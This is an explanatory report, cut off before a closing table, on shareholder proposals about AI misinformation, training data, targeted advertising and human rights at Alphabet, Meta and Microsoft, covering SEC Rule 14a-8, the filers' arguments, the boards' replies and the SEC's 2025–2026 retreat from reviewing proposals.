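# Shareholder resolutions on AI risk at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, 2023–2025

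## How a shareholder proposal reaches the ballot, and which AI proposals did

A shareholder proposal, or resolution, is an investor's request that a company prints in the voting materials for its annual meeting, where shareholders vote on it. Between 2023 and 2025, investors submitted about twenty proposals on artificial intelligence (AI) to Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) and Microsoft. Most asked the board to report on a risk, such as AI-made misinformation, the data used to train AI models, or the sale of AI to armies and oil companies. The boards recommended voting against the proposals, and none passed.

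Shareholder proposals reach the ballot through one federal regulation, Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Few shareholders attend annual meetings. Most vote by proxy, authorising someone else to cast their votes as they instruct on a card that the company sends out. A proposal that isn't on the card has almost no chance of passing. The SEC adopted the rule's forerunner in 1942 to get proposals onto the card.

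### From filing to count

The SEC's rule, *Shareholder proposals*, requires a filer to have held at least $2,000 of the company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two years, or $25,000 for one. Before the SEC amended the rule in 2020, holding $2,000 for one year was enough. An SEC guide to the amendments explains that they also stopped small shareholders from pooling their shares to reach a threshold. A filer may submit one proposal per meeting, of at most 500 words including the supporting argument, and must offer the company times to talk within a month of filing. Some filers withdraw their proposals at this stage because the company agrees to publish something.

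Nearly all proposals are advisory (lawyers say "precatory"), so they do not bind the board even if they win a majority. Because state corporate law puts the board in charge of managing the company, the SEC concluded that a proposal ordering the board to act is generally improper under that law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026). Filers therefore word their proposals as requests.

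A company can seek to keep a shareholder proposal off its ballot on thirteen grounds, such as having already done most of what the filer asks. The ground that matters most for AI is "ordinary business operations", which the SEC added in 1954 and which keeps day-to-day management out of shareholder votes. Read broadly, it would cover almost anything a technology company does with its software. In 1970, a federal appeals court considering a request that Dow Chemical stop making napalm worried that companies could dismiss practically any proposal as either too specific or too general. SEC guidance issued in 1976 generally lets a proposal through if it raises a significant policy question. A company can still exclude such a proposal if it micromanages, for example by dictating methods in fine detail.

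Until late 2025, a company unsure whether it could exclude a shareholder proposal would ask the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, in which staff said they would not recommend enforcement if the company did so. The company had to file its reasons at least 80 days before it filed its final voting materials, and it had to show that it could exclude the proposal. The shareholder who filed the proposal could respond. The letters were often only a few sentences long and were not binding, because only a court can decide whether an exclusion is lawful. But most companies that failed to get one included the proposal rather than risk enforcement, according to the *Petition Regarding Amendments to Rule 14a-8* (2026), by pension trustees and other investors.

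A proposal that survives appears in the proxy statement, the document that lists every item for the vote. The board may print a statement in opposition alongside the proposal, giving its reasons for opposing it. The filer normally sees this statement at least 30 days before the company files the final proxy statement, and can complain to the SEC's staff about false or misleading claims. Alphabet (2025) used one line of its meeting notice to recommend a vote against each of that year's stockholder proposals.

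Filers can also campaign through exempt solicitations, which are public filings that argue for a vote without collecting anyone's proxy. In one example, *The case for voting FOR Proposal 9 on the 2024 Proxy Ballot* (2024), the National Legal and Policy Center asks Microsoft's shareholders not to send it their proxy cards. Large investors also buy research and voting recommendations from firms called proxy advisers.

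The filer or a representative must present the proposal at the meeting. If neither appears and there is no good cause, the company can keep the filer's proposals off its ballot for the next two calendar years. After the meeting, the company publishes the count. Microsoft (2025) calculates support as votes for divided by the total of votes for and against, so abstentions and shares for which brokers have no voting instructions have no effect.

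The result also affects whether shareholders can raise the subject again. A company may exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject as one in its proxy materials from the past five years if the latest vote took place within the past three years and support in that vote fell below a threshold. The threshold is 5% after one vote, 15% after two, and 25% after three or more.

### Who holds the votes

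Every Microsoft share carries one vote. Meta and Alphabet have dual-class shares, meaning that some shares, mostly held by the founders, carry more votes than ordinary ones. Meta's Class B shares have ten votes each and its Class A shares have one. In 2024, Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, held an estimated 13.5% of the company's stock but about 61% of its votes, according to ESG Investor's *AI Proposals Ask Tech Giants to go "Beyond Platitudes"*. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a narrow majority of the votes through ten-vote shares, and the company also has a class of stock with no votes.

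No proposal that Zuckerberg opposes can pass at Meta. His voting control also makes it harder to resubmit one. If he casts 61% of the votes against a proposal and everyone else votes, the other shareholders control 39%, so the resubmission thresholds of 5%, 15% and 25% become roughly 13%, 38% and 64% of their votes. A proposal that has been voted on three times therefore needs almost two thirds of the outside shareholders' votes to be safe from exclusion the next time. At Microsoft, it would need a quarter of all votes cast.

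### The AI proposals and their filers

Arjuna Capital, an investment firm that campaigns on environmental and social issues, brought a proposal about misinformation from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video) to Microsoft in December 2023. In 2024 it filed similar proposals at Alphabet and, with the non-profit Open MIC, at Meta. That year the oil company ExxonMobil sued Arjuna and another investor, Follow This, over a climate proposal. ExxonMobil continued the case against Arjuna after the firm promised not to file such a proposal there again, and a federal judge dismissed it in June 2024.

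The requests about targeted advertising, which concern the systems that decide which user sees which advertisement, came from other investors. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024) published the version for Alphabet's 2024 meeting. A coalition led by SHARE, a Canadian shareholder association, made the request again in 2025, according to SHARE's *Alphabet urged to address AI-related risks of targeted ads* (2025). In *Alphabet 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders Statement on Proposal Number 12*, Schelde (2025) named the filers as the Danish pension fund AkademikerPension, the United Church of Canada Pension Plan and nine other shareholders.

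Conservative groups also filed proposals. The National Legal and Policy Center concentrated on where AI developers get their data, and raised the subject with Microsoft again in 2025 (*NLPC Again Presses Microsoft to Increase AI Risk Transparency*, 2025). The National Center for Public Policy Research promoted an audit of a cybersecurity programme that Microsoft offers free to European governments (*Microsoft Shareholders Push for Stricter Oversight of European Security Program*, 2025). Alphabet and Microsoft also faced near-identical requests about bias against religious or political views in generative AI. The Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network, has the texts in its database under the titles *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI* and *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft Corporation*.

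Two other proposals concerned Microsoft's customers. In 2024, As You Sow, a shareholder advocacy group, asked about AI tools for oil and gas companies, according to a summary by Moomoo (2024). In July 2025, 59 shareholders filed a proposal about human rights due diligence, according to *Risky Business* (2025), a briefing in support of the proposal. Human rights due diligence is the process a company uses to find and prevent harm to people's rights from its products, customers and suppliers.

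The table groups the main proposals by request. A dash marks a request listed without its filer.

| Request | Lead filer | Company and meeting date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report on misinformation from generative AI | Arjuna Capital | Microsoft, 7 Dec 2023 and 10 Dec 2024; Meta, 29 May 2024; Alphabet, 7 June 2024 |
| Human rights assessment of targeted advertising | Mercy Investment Services (Meta); SHARE coalition (Alphabet, 2025) | Meta, 31 May 2023 and 29 May 2024; Alphabet, 2 June 2023, 7 June 2024 and 6 June 2025 |
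| Board committee oversight of AI | Trillium Asset Management | Alphabet, 7 June 2024 |
| Report on the data used to develop AI | National Legal and Policy Center | Microsoft, 10 Dec 2024 and 5 Dec 2025; Meta, 28 May 2025; Alphabet, 6 June 2025 |
| Report on AI tools for oil and gas | As You Sow (2024) | Microsoft, 10 Dec 2024 and 5 Dec 2025 |
| Report on religious and political bias in generative AI | — | Alphabet, 6 June 2025; Microsoft, 5 Dec 2025 |
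| Report on military and surveillance customers in conflict areas | — | Alphabet, 6 June 2025 |
| Report on human rights due diligence | Group of 59 shareholders | Microsoft, 5 Dec 2025 |
| Censorship audit of the European security programme | National Center for Public Policy Research | Microsoft, 5 Dec 2025 |

Deciding which proposals count as AI proposals is partly a matter of judgment. Hong's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* also counts proposals that never mention AI if the company's business depends heavily on it. The table uses a narrower definition. It includes the requests about military customers, because that dispute is largely over AI and cloud services, but leaves out a Microsoft proposal about running data centres in countries with poor human rights records.

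None of the lead filers named in the table is a union or a union's fund. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, ran its own AI campaign elsewhere, with proposals at Apple, Disney, Comcast, Amazon, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery. In early January 2024, the SEC's staff refused to let Apple and Disney exclude the proposals as ordinary business. The refusals did not bind staff in later cases, but they showed other filers that a request for a report on AI could survive the exclusion most likely to block it. *Shareholders Prod Big Tech, Entertainment Giants Over AI Risks* (Hudson, 2024) reported that the AFL-CIO later withdrew its proposals at Disney and Comcast after the companies agreed to disclose more about their use of AI.

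### How the route narrowed

In February 2025 the SEC's staff issued Staff Legal Bulletin 14M, which replaced a more permissive bulletin from 2021. The new guidance again emphasized whether an issue is significant for the particular company rather than for society at large. It also restored an older, stricter reading of micromanagement. Companies' requests to exclude proposals surged, according to Minerva Analytics, a British voting-research firm. The number of environmental and social proposals on US ballots fell sharply that season, but Hong found no drop in the number of AI proposals.

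The staff then stopped reviewing most exclusions. During the government shutdown of October 2025, Microsoft left a proposal for an independent board chair off its ballot without the staff's written support, a step that Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft in Rare Move Skips SEC Input to Bar Investor Plan* (2025) described as rare. On 17 November the staff adopted a policy of not responding to exclusion requests in the coming season, except where a proposal was allegedly improper under state law. They cited the backlog from the shutdown. A company could still get a letter of "no objection" by declaring that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, but the staff did not check whether it did. On 14 August 2026 they ended both the letters and the state-law exception (Brady, Breheny and colleagues, *SEC Staff Withdraws From the Shareholder Proposal Process*, 2026). Companies must still file their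 reasons 80 days ahead and send a copy to the shareholder who filed the proposal.

How much this hurt AI proposals is hard to measure. The investors' *Petition Regarding Amendments to Rule 14a-8* drew on a study of the 2026 season by the Shareholder Rights Group, an association of filers, which found that companies cited ordinary business as grounds for 28% of exclusions. In roughly 64% of those cases, earlier staff decisions did not clearly settle the question. The petitioners argue that new subjects such as AI suffer most, because there is little precedent to protect them. That is plausible, but the 64% also includes reworded versions of old proposals and does not separate out AI. The petitioners concede that some companies printed proposals they could have lawfully excluded, to avoid being sued. Six filers went to court. The petitioners also complain that companies weighed how likely a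 filer was to sue, so small shareholders, with less money for a lawsuit, were the easiest to refuse.

Lawyers who advise companies saw the August step as less of a change. Keel, May and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* that companies had been making their own legal judgments all season and lost only a formality. SEC chairman Paul Atkins had said in July that "the world did not end" when staff stopped replying.

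On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own governing documents. Its main reason is legal. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, Atkins (2026) argued that Congress never authorised the SEC to decide which subjects are proper for a shareholder vote. The SEC's fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), adds policy reasons: the rule's original justifications have weakened or never held up in practice, it draws the agency into judging state law, and it has kept states and companies from developing their own arrangements.

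The claim about authority conflicts with a 1947 ruling, *SEC v. Transamerica*, in which a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's power to issue the rule. The petitioners also list releases from 1976 to 2022 in which they say the agency itself affirmed that power. A court might not agree today, but opponents could cite this history in a lawsuit.

Their practical objection is that state law may offer shareholders very little. In *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), James McRitchie, an individual investor who campaigns for shareholder rights, argues that access would depend partly on bylaws that boards can often change without a shareholder vote. A companion amendment would let management vote other people's proxies on proposals missing from its proxy card, unless each shareholder ticked a box to refuse. McRitchie also objects that the SEC estimates savings of about $39.6 million a year, or some $49,000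 per proposal, but puts no dollar value on any benefit of the rule. Atkins expects competition between states to produce sensible frameworks, while market participants quoted in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) fear a race to the bottom.

Public comments closed on 20 November 2026. At the start of December the SEC had not taken its final vote, which could come before the 2027 annual meeting season, and experts expected that litigation might delay a rescission. The rule therefore remains in force, but SEC staff are not settling disputes over it.

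In September 2026, Microsoft agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). The agreement settled a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center, which filed the same request at Procter & Gamble and Oracle, according to Mr. CorpGov (2026) in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*. Microsoft's next meeting is on 8 December 2026, and the human rights due diligence proposal is on the ballot again. The lead filer this time is a Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary (Investor Advocates for Social Justice, 2026, *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper*).

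## What the filers asked for and why

Most filers asked the companies to publish an assessment of a particular harm and evidence that their safeguards against it worked. The main exception was Trillium Asset Management's request to Alphabet, which would have changed the written duties of a board committee.

### Misinformation

Arjuna Capital filed the first misinformation proposal on behalf of Krist Novoselic, a Microsoft shareholder and bassist of the rock band Nirvana. It worked with Open MIC (the Open Media and Information Companies Initiative), which runs shareholder campaigns at technology companies. The co-filers included the campaign group Ekō, the investment firm Azzad Asset Management and the Meyer Memorial Trust, according to Arjuna Capital's *Microsoft Investors Weigh in on Generative Artificial Intelligence’s Mis- and Disinformation Problem*. Novoselic presented the proposal at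 the meeting. He accused Microsoft of releasing generative AI without appropriate guardrails, as Goldman (2024) reported in *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings*.

Shareholders vote on a proposal's "resolved" clause, and the rest of the text argues for it. The clause in *Report on Misinformation and Disinformation*, the Microsoft proposal, asks for a public report, updated every year, that covers:

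- the risks to Microsoft's operations and finances from its role in generating or spreading misinformation through AI
- the risks to public welfare
- the steps, if any, that the company plans to take to remedy the harm
- how effective those steps are

The financial risks give investors who care only about Microsoft's share price a reason to vote yes. The public-welfare part covers harm that may never appear in Microsoft's accounts, such as voters believing a forged recording.

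Most of the argument was about effectiveness. Microsoft had already promised an annual report on how it governs AI, but Arjuna Capital (2023) replied in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* that this would only outline general policies and practices. Microsoft published the first report in May 2024. Open MIC accepted that the report made the company more transparent, but the filers filed again in July because it did not meet their key demands. They wanted an assessment of how Microsoft's principles "are actually working", as Arjuna Capital and Open MIC (2024) put it in their *Notice of Exempt Solicitation*.

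However, the clause does not define effectiveness or specify how to measure it. It also lets the company omit proprietary information, which could include the internal test results that investors would most want to see.

The 2024 versions differ slightly. At Meta, *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation Risks* (2024) asks how the company "will measure" the effectiveness of its remedies, so a plan for measuring it might have satisfied the request. The Alphabet text, which the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) lists as *Report on Generative AI Misinformation/Disinformation Risks*, also covers content that AI has "amplified". In its supporting argument, the filers warn that AI tools for precise ad targeting could spread disinformation among voters.

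The filers cited product failures and signs of haste. They noted that Microsoft had eliminated its AI ethics and society team in March 2023, and that Meta had split up its team for preventing AI harms that November. Arjuna Capital cited a Washington Post test in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave inadequate or inaccurate answers to about 10% of questions. For Alphabet, Arjuna's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2024) cited a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which researchers asked Google's Bard chatbot to role-play and it produced false narratives on 78% of the topics they tried. In the days before Meta's vote, *A message to META investors* (2024) reported that Meta had approved AI-generated advertisements in India that broke its own policy.

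Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Arjuna's 2023 list includes fake bomb threats and phone scams that used cloned voices, but doesn't connect them to Microsoft's products. The firm also said that Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion after Bard made a factual error in a launch demonstration, and by $96 billion after Gemini produced historically inaccurate images. Those figures show that investors reacted to the launches, but they don't separate losses caused by false output from losses caused by fear that Google was falling behind OpenAI.

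### Who is liable for what a chatbot writes

The filers' main legal argument concerned Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. If one Facebook user defames another, the victim can sue the author but generally not Meta. The filers reasoned that a court might hold a company responsible for its chatbot's answers, because the company's own model generates them.

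The filers' doubts about Section 230 protection varied in strength. In the 2023 Microsoft proposal, they wrote that it "may not apply" and cited Senator Ron Wyden, who wrote the law, as saying that it doesn't protect companies from the consequences of their own products. At Meta and Alphabet in 2024, they called protection unlikely. By October 2024, Arjuna and Open MIC were telling Microsoft's shareholders only that there was "no guarantee" of protection.

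The cautious wording has held up best. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in 2023 that Section 230 would not protect chatbots, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor, told Nolan (2025) for *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* that an AI system that extracts quotations and snippets, as a search engine does, will often keep the protection, while one that composes new text looks more like an author. But Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Nolan that courts tend to apply the protection as broadly as they can, and that some have excused companies whose algorithms treat all content neutrally.

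American courts have mostly ruled on related questions. In December 2024, a federal court in California found that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. In March 2026, the same court let investors proceed with claims against Meta over advertisements for a penny-stock fraud, because they had adequately alleged that the scammers used Meta's generative AI tools (Bloomberg Government, *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims*, 2026). In *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring found no fixed rule for how much a platform must contribute to content before it loses protection.

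In Germany, where Section 230 does not apply, a Munich court ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims In Its AI Overviews* (2026).

A company that loses Section 230 protection can still win the lawsuit. The plaintiffs in the Meta advertising case lost anyway, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog. OpenAI defeated a radio host's defamation claim over a ChatGPT fabrication without invoking Section 230, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*.

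The argument also covers only part of what the filers asked about. A chatbot that gives the wrong election date may do real damage without giving any individual grounds to sue. When users post AI-made videos on Facebook, Meta can still rely on the ordinary legal protection for users' content.

### A line in a committee's charter

Trillium, a Boston investment firm, filed its 2024 proposal at Alphabet with Mercy Investment Services, which invests for a Catholic order. They asked the board to amend the charter of its Audit and Compliance Committee to make the committee responsible for overseeing Alphabet's AI activities and ensuring that managers fully carried out the company's AI Principles, public commitments dating from 2018.

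Trillium Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2024) gave two main reasons why adding a few words about AI to the charter would matter. First, the charter already listed data privacy, security, and civil and human rights, and Trillium considered AI at least as important. Second, if the charter assigned the duty explicitly, shareholders would know which directors to blame and could vote against them, press them in meetings or sue them.

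Trillium suspected that the board opposed the change because it wanted to limit its own liability. It offered no evidence of that motive, but directors would have had a reason to resist, because Trillium intended the change partly to increase their liability.

Trillium's model was Microsoft, whose Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee already had "responsible artificial intelligence" in its charter. Trillium could therefore present its request as a way for Alphabet to catch up with a competitor. It also cited three forms of board oversight that the proxy adviser ISS considered acceptable: the board or a committee takes responsibility for AI, at least one director has AI expertise, or the company sets up an AI ethics board. Trillium said it saw no sign, beyond unsupported assertions, that Alphabet had any of these. It added that Google was restructuring its small internal AI ethics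 team, which had lost its leader, and that the board had not mentioned this in its statement in opposition.

The comparison with Microsoft has limits, because a charter clarifies who is responsible but doesn't show what the committee found or did. Later that year, Arjuna and Open MIC still complained that investors could not tell whether Microsoft's safeguards worked. SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) shows that investors brought AI board oversight back to Alphabet's ballot that year.

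### Human rights

The human rights proposals relied heavily on the companies' own promises. Alphabet and Microsoft both say they follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which call for human rights due diligence, and the filers asked to see the results of that due diligence.

At Alphabet, SHARE and its partners, including the United Church of Canada Pension Plan and the hospital group CommonSpirit Health, wanted an independent assessment of how the company's targeted advertising system affects human rights. Companies track people's activity across the internet, algorithms infer their interests, and automated auctions decide within seconds which advertisement each person sees. In its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation*, SHARE (2024) reported that advertising brought in more than $237 billion for Alphabet in 2023, over three quarters of its revenue. Google had already published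 a summary of a human rights assessment for a tool that recognises celebrities' faces, and SHARE argued that a system affecting billions of people deserved at least as much scrutiny.

SHARE's main worry was that these systems would discriminate. Developers train them on data that reflects existing biases, so an algorithm may favour one group even if no advertiser requests this. SHARE also criticised Google's rules for job, housing and credit advertisements in the US and Canada, which did not mention targeting by race, though it acknowledged that other Google policies ban personalising advertisements by race. It had better evidence that Google enforced its policies weakly. In April 2024, the advocacy groups Access Now and Global Witness had reported that YouTube was failing to detect advertisements carrying disinformation about India's election.

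SHARE saw the largest legal risk in Europe, where the Digital Services Act bars platforms from using sensitive data such as race or religion to target advertisements, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. American discrimination law may be less of a threat. In the penny-stock case, the plaintiffs claimed that targeting people by race or national origin broke California's civil rights law. The California court rejected that claim because the plaintiffs had received the advertisements rather than being excluded from them.

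Mercy's similar request at Meta followed a 2022 vote there on a proposal for a report on the effects of the company's advertising policies.

Two Microsoft proposals dealt with governments and other customers. In the 2024 text, PRI's *Report on Data Operations in Human Rights Hotspots*, the filers asked about putting cloud data centres in countries with serious human rights problems, especially Saudi Arabia. They cited pervasive state surveillance there and the conviction of a former Twitter employee who had spied for the Saudi government. Microsoft pointed to the Trusted Cloud Principles, an industry commitment to support lawful and transparent government requests for data. The filers objected that no recognised body oversees those principles and that Saudi law gives state agencies access to data. The request would apply to any cloud service, whether or not it used AI.

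The 2025 proposal, PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*, names AI directly and asks whether Microsoft's checks effectively prevent, identify and address customers' uses of its AI and cloud products that violate human rights or the laws of war. The filers cited reports that Israel had used Microsoft's services in attacks on Palestinian civilians. They also said that Chinese start-ups from a Microsoft support programme later worked with police in Xinjiang, where the government represses the Uyghur minority.

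Microsoft had said it found no evidence to date that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. The filers replied that it hadn't defined "harm", described its assessments or named the outside firm it hired. Microsoft had also admitted that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, so its failure to find evidence of harm is weak evidence that those uses were harmless. The admission is the filers' best evidence, because it comes from the company and does not depend on whether any particular allegation is true.

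### Training data and the conservative case

The National Legal and Policy Center, based in Falls Church, Virginia, asked for a report with almost the same structure as Arjuna's but on a different subject, the "unethical or improper usage of external data" in building AI. The resolved clause of its 2025 proposal at Microsoft, *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight*, covers risks to operations, finances and public welfare, the steps the company takes, and how it measures their effectiveness.

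The group argued that developers need more high-quality data than the public internet can supply, and may therefore take personal information, copyrighted work or customers' business secrets. Its examples at Microsoft included the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI, and Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots of what users do and makes them searchable. PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* cites, among other examples, a settlement in which Google agreed to delete data it had collected from people browsing in "private" mode.

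Much of this could also appear in a progressive filer's letter. The National Legal and Policy Center's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* for Microsoft's 2024 meeting warns of lawsuits and of fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue under the EU's data protection law. It also argues that Microsoft could win customers from its rivals by taking privacy more seriously. The group cites a forecast that generative AI could be a $1.3 trillion market by 2032, in which even a small gain in share would be worth tens of billions of dollars. It gives no evidence that privacy affects customers' choice of AI products enough to produce such a gain.

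The two camps disagreed about the government's role. Arjuna treated new AI rules as something Microsoft should prepare for and help shape. The National Legal and Policy Center feared that the federal government would use its contracts with Microsoft to influence what the company's AI could say. It presented this as a possibility and did not show that it had happened. It also noted that Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sat on OpenAI's board, and it saw official campaigns against "misinformation" as a way to control speech.

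In 2025, a Microsoft shareholder filed a proposal on religious and political bias, which PRI lists as a report on "censorship" in generative AI. The filer objected to rules against misinformation and hate speech, arguing that these terms are vague and invite companies to suppress legitimate opinions. The filer saw such controls as the danger, whereas Arjuna was concerned that controls on misinformation were too weak.

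The two sides used some of the same evidence. Arjuna and Open MIC cited the World Economic Forum's ranking of misinformation as the top short-term global risk to show how serious the problem was, while the censorship proposal cited it as a sign of pressure to restrict speech. Arjuna described Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis as false content, and the censorship proposal used the model's images of black founding fathers as an example of heavy-handed censorship. A company could report on both risks, but stricter content filters might please one group and confirm the other's fears.

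### Investors who own the whole market

Arjuna also argued that harm to society eventually reaches shareholders through their other investments. Large funds own shares in thousands of companies, so their returns depend mostly on the economy as a whole. If a product adds $1 billion to one company's value but causes $3 billion of losses at others, a fund that owns 1% of every company gains $10 million and loses $30 million. A founder with most of his wealth in the first company would still profit.

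The argument suits Meta particularly well because institutional investors held 75% of its publicly traded shares in June 2023, while Mark Zuckerberg controlled the company and owned Meta stock worth tens of billions of dollars. James McRitchie, the shareholder-rights campaigner, made the argument in a lawsuit claiming that Meta's directors had breached their duties by ignoring the interests of diversified shareholders. The Shareholder Commons, a non-profit that promotes this view of investing, supported his lawsuit, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024).

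In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled against McRitchie, holding that a company's directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company. The judge accepted that a company can profit by pushing costs onto others, as a polluting factory does, but doubted that changing directors' duties was the right remedy. A company that wants its directors to serve diversified investors can write that into its certificate of incorporation.

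This is the argument's main weakness when made to a board. Shareholders can still vote for a report because they worry about the rest of their portfolio, but directors can answer that their job is to look after this company. That helps explain why the filers cited risks to the company as well as risks to public welfare.

Arjuna cited research linking diversified portfolios to economic output, but did not estimate how much AI misinformation reduces that output. Its most concrete example was a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which caused a brief dip in the stock market in 2023. A full estimate would also have to include AI's benefits to other companies. If those benefits exceeded the harms, the same reasoning would favour faster development.

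### Loss of control

These requests concerned harms that the filers said were already happening, or the oversight of current business. The filers did not ask any company in them to report on loss of control, the risk that developers cannot stop an AI system that acts against their wishes.

Some filers mentioned extreme risks. Arjuna's letters to Microsoft and Alphabet shareholders cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They also quote the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Arjuna used both as evidence that the companies were moving too fast, but asked only about misinformation. In the Meta and Alphabet proposals, the filers also accuse the companies of failing to address "existential" risks or threats, but the resolved clauses don't mention them.

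Trillium's request came closest to addressing loss of control, because a committee responsible for all of Alphabet's AI activities could have examined that risk. However, Trillium based its case on botched product launches, competitive pressure and declining public trust.

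## Why the boards said no, and what the companies disclosed

The boards rarely disputed that AI could cause harm. They argued that their companies already managed the risks and already published enough about them.

### The boards' case, company by company

Microsoft's directors opposed the resolution mainly by pointing to existing reports. Their statement in opposition, in Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2023* (2023), cited the company's filings under the European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation and a similar Australian code. The latest EU filing, from September 2023, already covered generative AI. Microsoft had also promised the US government in July 2023 that it would publish an annual report on how it governs AI, with the first due before June 2024.

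The board also answered the filers' point about Microsoft's closed AI ethics team. It said the final closure affected seven people, after other members had moved to product design teams, and that nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. That is a good answer to the suggestion that Microsoft was abandoning the work, although staff numbers don't show whether the safeguards were effective.

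By the second vote, in December 2024, the board had more to cite. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024) describes the first transparency report and the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive AI in the 2024 Elections, an industry agreement with eight commitments on matters such as detecting deepfakes. Microsoft's image generator, Designer, now attached to each picture a cryptographic record of which AI system had made it and when.

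In reply to the National Legal and Policy Center's request about training data, the board said Microsoft used public web pages, licensed material, some consumer data, AI-generated data and human feedback, and excluded paywalled pages and sites that had opted out. It also said, correctly, that OpenAI was a separate organisation that managed its own data. But Microsoft builds products on OpenAI's models, so how OpenAI gathered its data is part of the risk the filer asked about.

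Alphabet's board described technical safeguards in more detail. According to Alphabet's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024), Google tests its models by trying to provoke bad answers, trains them further on the results, and uses separate classifiers to block problematic outputs. Users of its Gemini chatbot can press a button to check an answer against Google Search. The board conceded that language models sometimes produce incorrect answers. It also cited reports under EU rules and the company's AI Principles, which listed applications Google would not pursue.

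The board opposed Trillium's request for a line on AI in the audit committee's charter, arguing that AI oversight was already in place. It said the full board was ultimately responsible for risk and had discussed AI "regularly and extensively", with updates from the audit committee and senior managers. It also said the committee's charter covered AI through broader categories of risk, which let it be "nimble and flexible" as new problems arose. The board added that whether the charter mentioned a topic did not show how much time the committee spent on it.

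A year later, the board gave a more specific answer to the request about training data. It said in Alphabet's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) that Google keeps an auditable record of its AI models and applications, including where their data came from and how Google used it. Publishers can also opt their sites out of some of Google's AI training. But shareholders cannot inspect the record, and the board did not offer to publish the results of an audit.

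Meta's board said that it oversaw AI risks, including misinformation, "both directly and through its committees". Meta's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) argued that the priority was to catch harmful content, whether or not AI made it. Meta therefore applied the same rules to AI-generated content as to other content, and had more than 90 fact-checking partners working in over 60 languages. It also published quarterly figures on enforcement. Meta was still building some safeguards, including a system to label AI images made with other companies' tools.

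Meta's board said the requested assessment of targeted advertising was unnecessary because the company had already assessed human rights risks across its business in 2022 and 2023. However, Meta's own human rights team led that assessment, while the filers wanted an independent one. Meta also dealt with targeted advertising under privacy, although the filers were worried about discrimination as well. The board separately described a system, introduced first in the United States, that makes the audience for housing, job and credit advertisements more closely resemble the people eligible to see them.

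### Three arguments and the filers' replies

The boards' most common argument was that a new report would duplicate existing ones. The filers replied that those reports described policies, whereas they wanted evidence that the policies worked. Open MIC's *Generative AI & Disinformation* accused Meta of avoiding the issue by pointing to its investments in policies, tools and partnerships. The boards' argument is fair where the figures already exist, because shareholders gain little from paying to reprint them, but it is weaker where a shareholder would have to piece together an answer from European filings, product papers and blog posts, and might still not find it.

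Boards also argued that directors already oversaw the risk. Trillium replied that Alphabet had offered only assertions, and that a written duty would show shareholders which directors to hold responsible. Alphabet's point about charters is reasonable, since a committee can neglect a topic that its charter names. But it doesn't address Trillium's point about accountability, because if the full board is responsible for AI, a dissatisfied shareholder has no particular director to vote against.

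The boards also implied that directors were better placed than shareholders to judge what was needed. Alphabet cited its directors' "deep technical expertise in computer science", and Meta's board concluded that a report "would not provide additional benefit" to shareholders. Directors do see confidential information that investors don't. The filers could accept this and still want a report, because they were asking for information they lacked. The boards' argument would be stronger against a proposal on how engineers should build a product.

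Outsiders can compare the claims about existing reports and oversight with what the companies did next, but the claim about directors' knowledge is hard to test because the evidence is confidential.

### Did Microsoft's report supply what the filers wanted?

Microsoft published its first *Responsible AI Transparency Report* in May 2024, as promised. The table compares the filers' request with the evidence Microsoft's board cited that October from the report and other publications.

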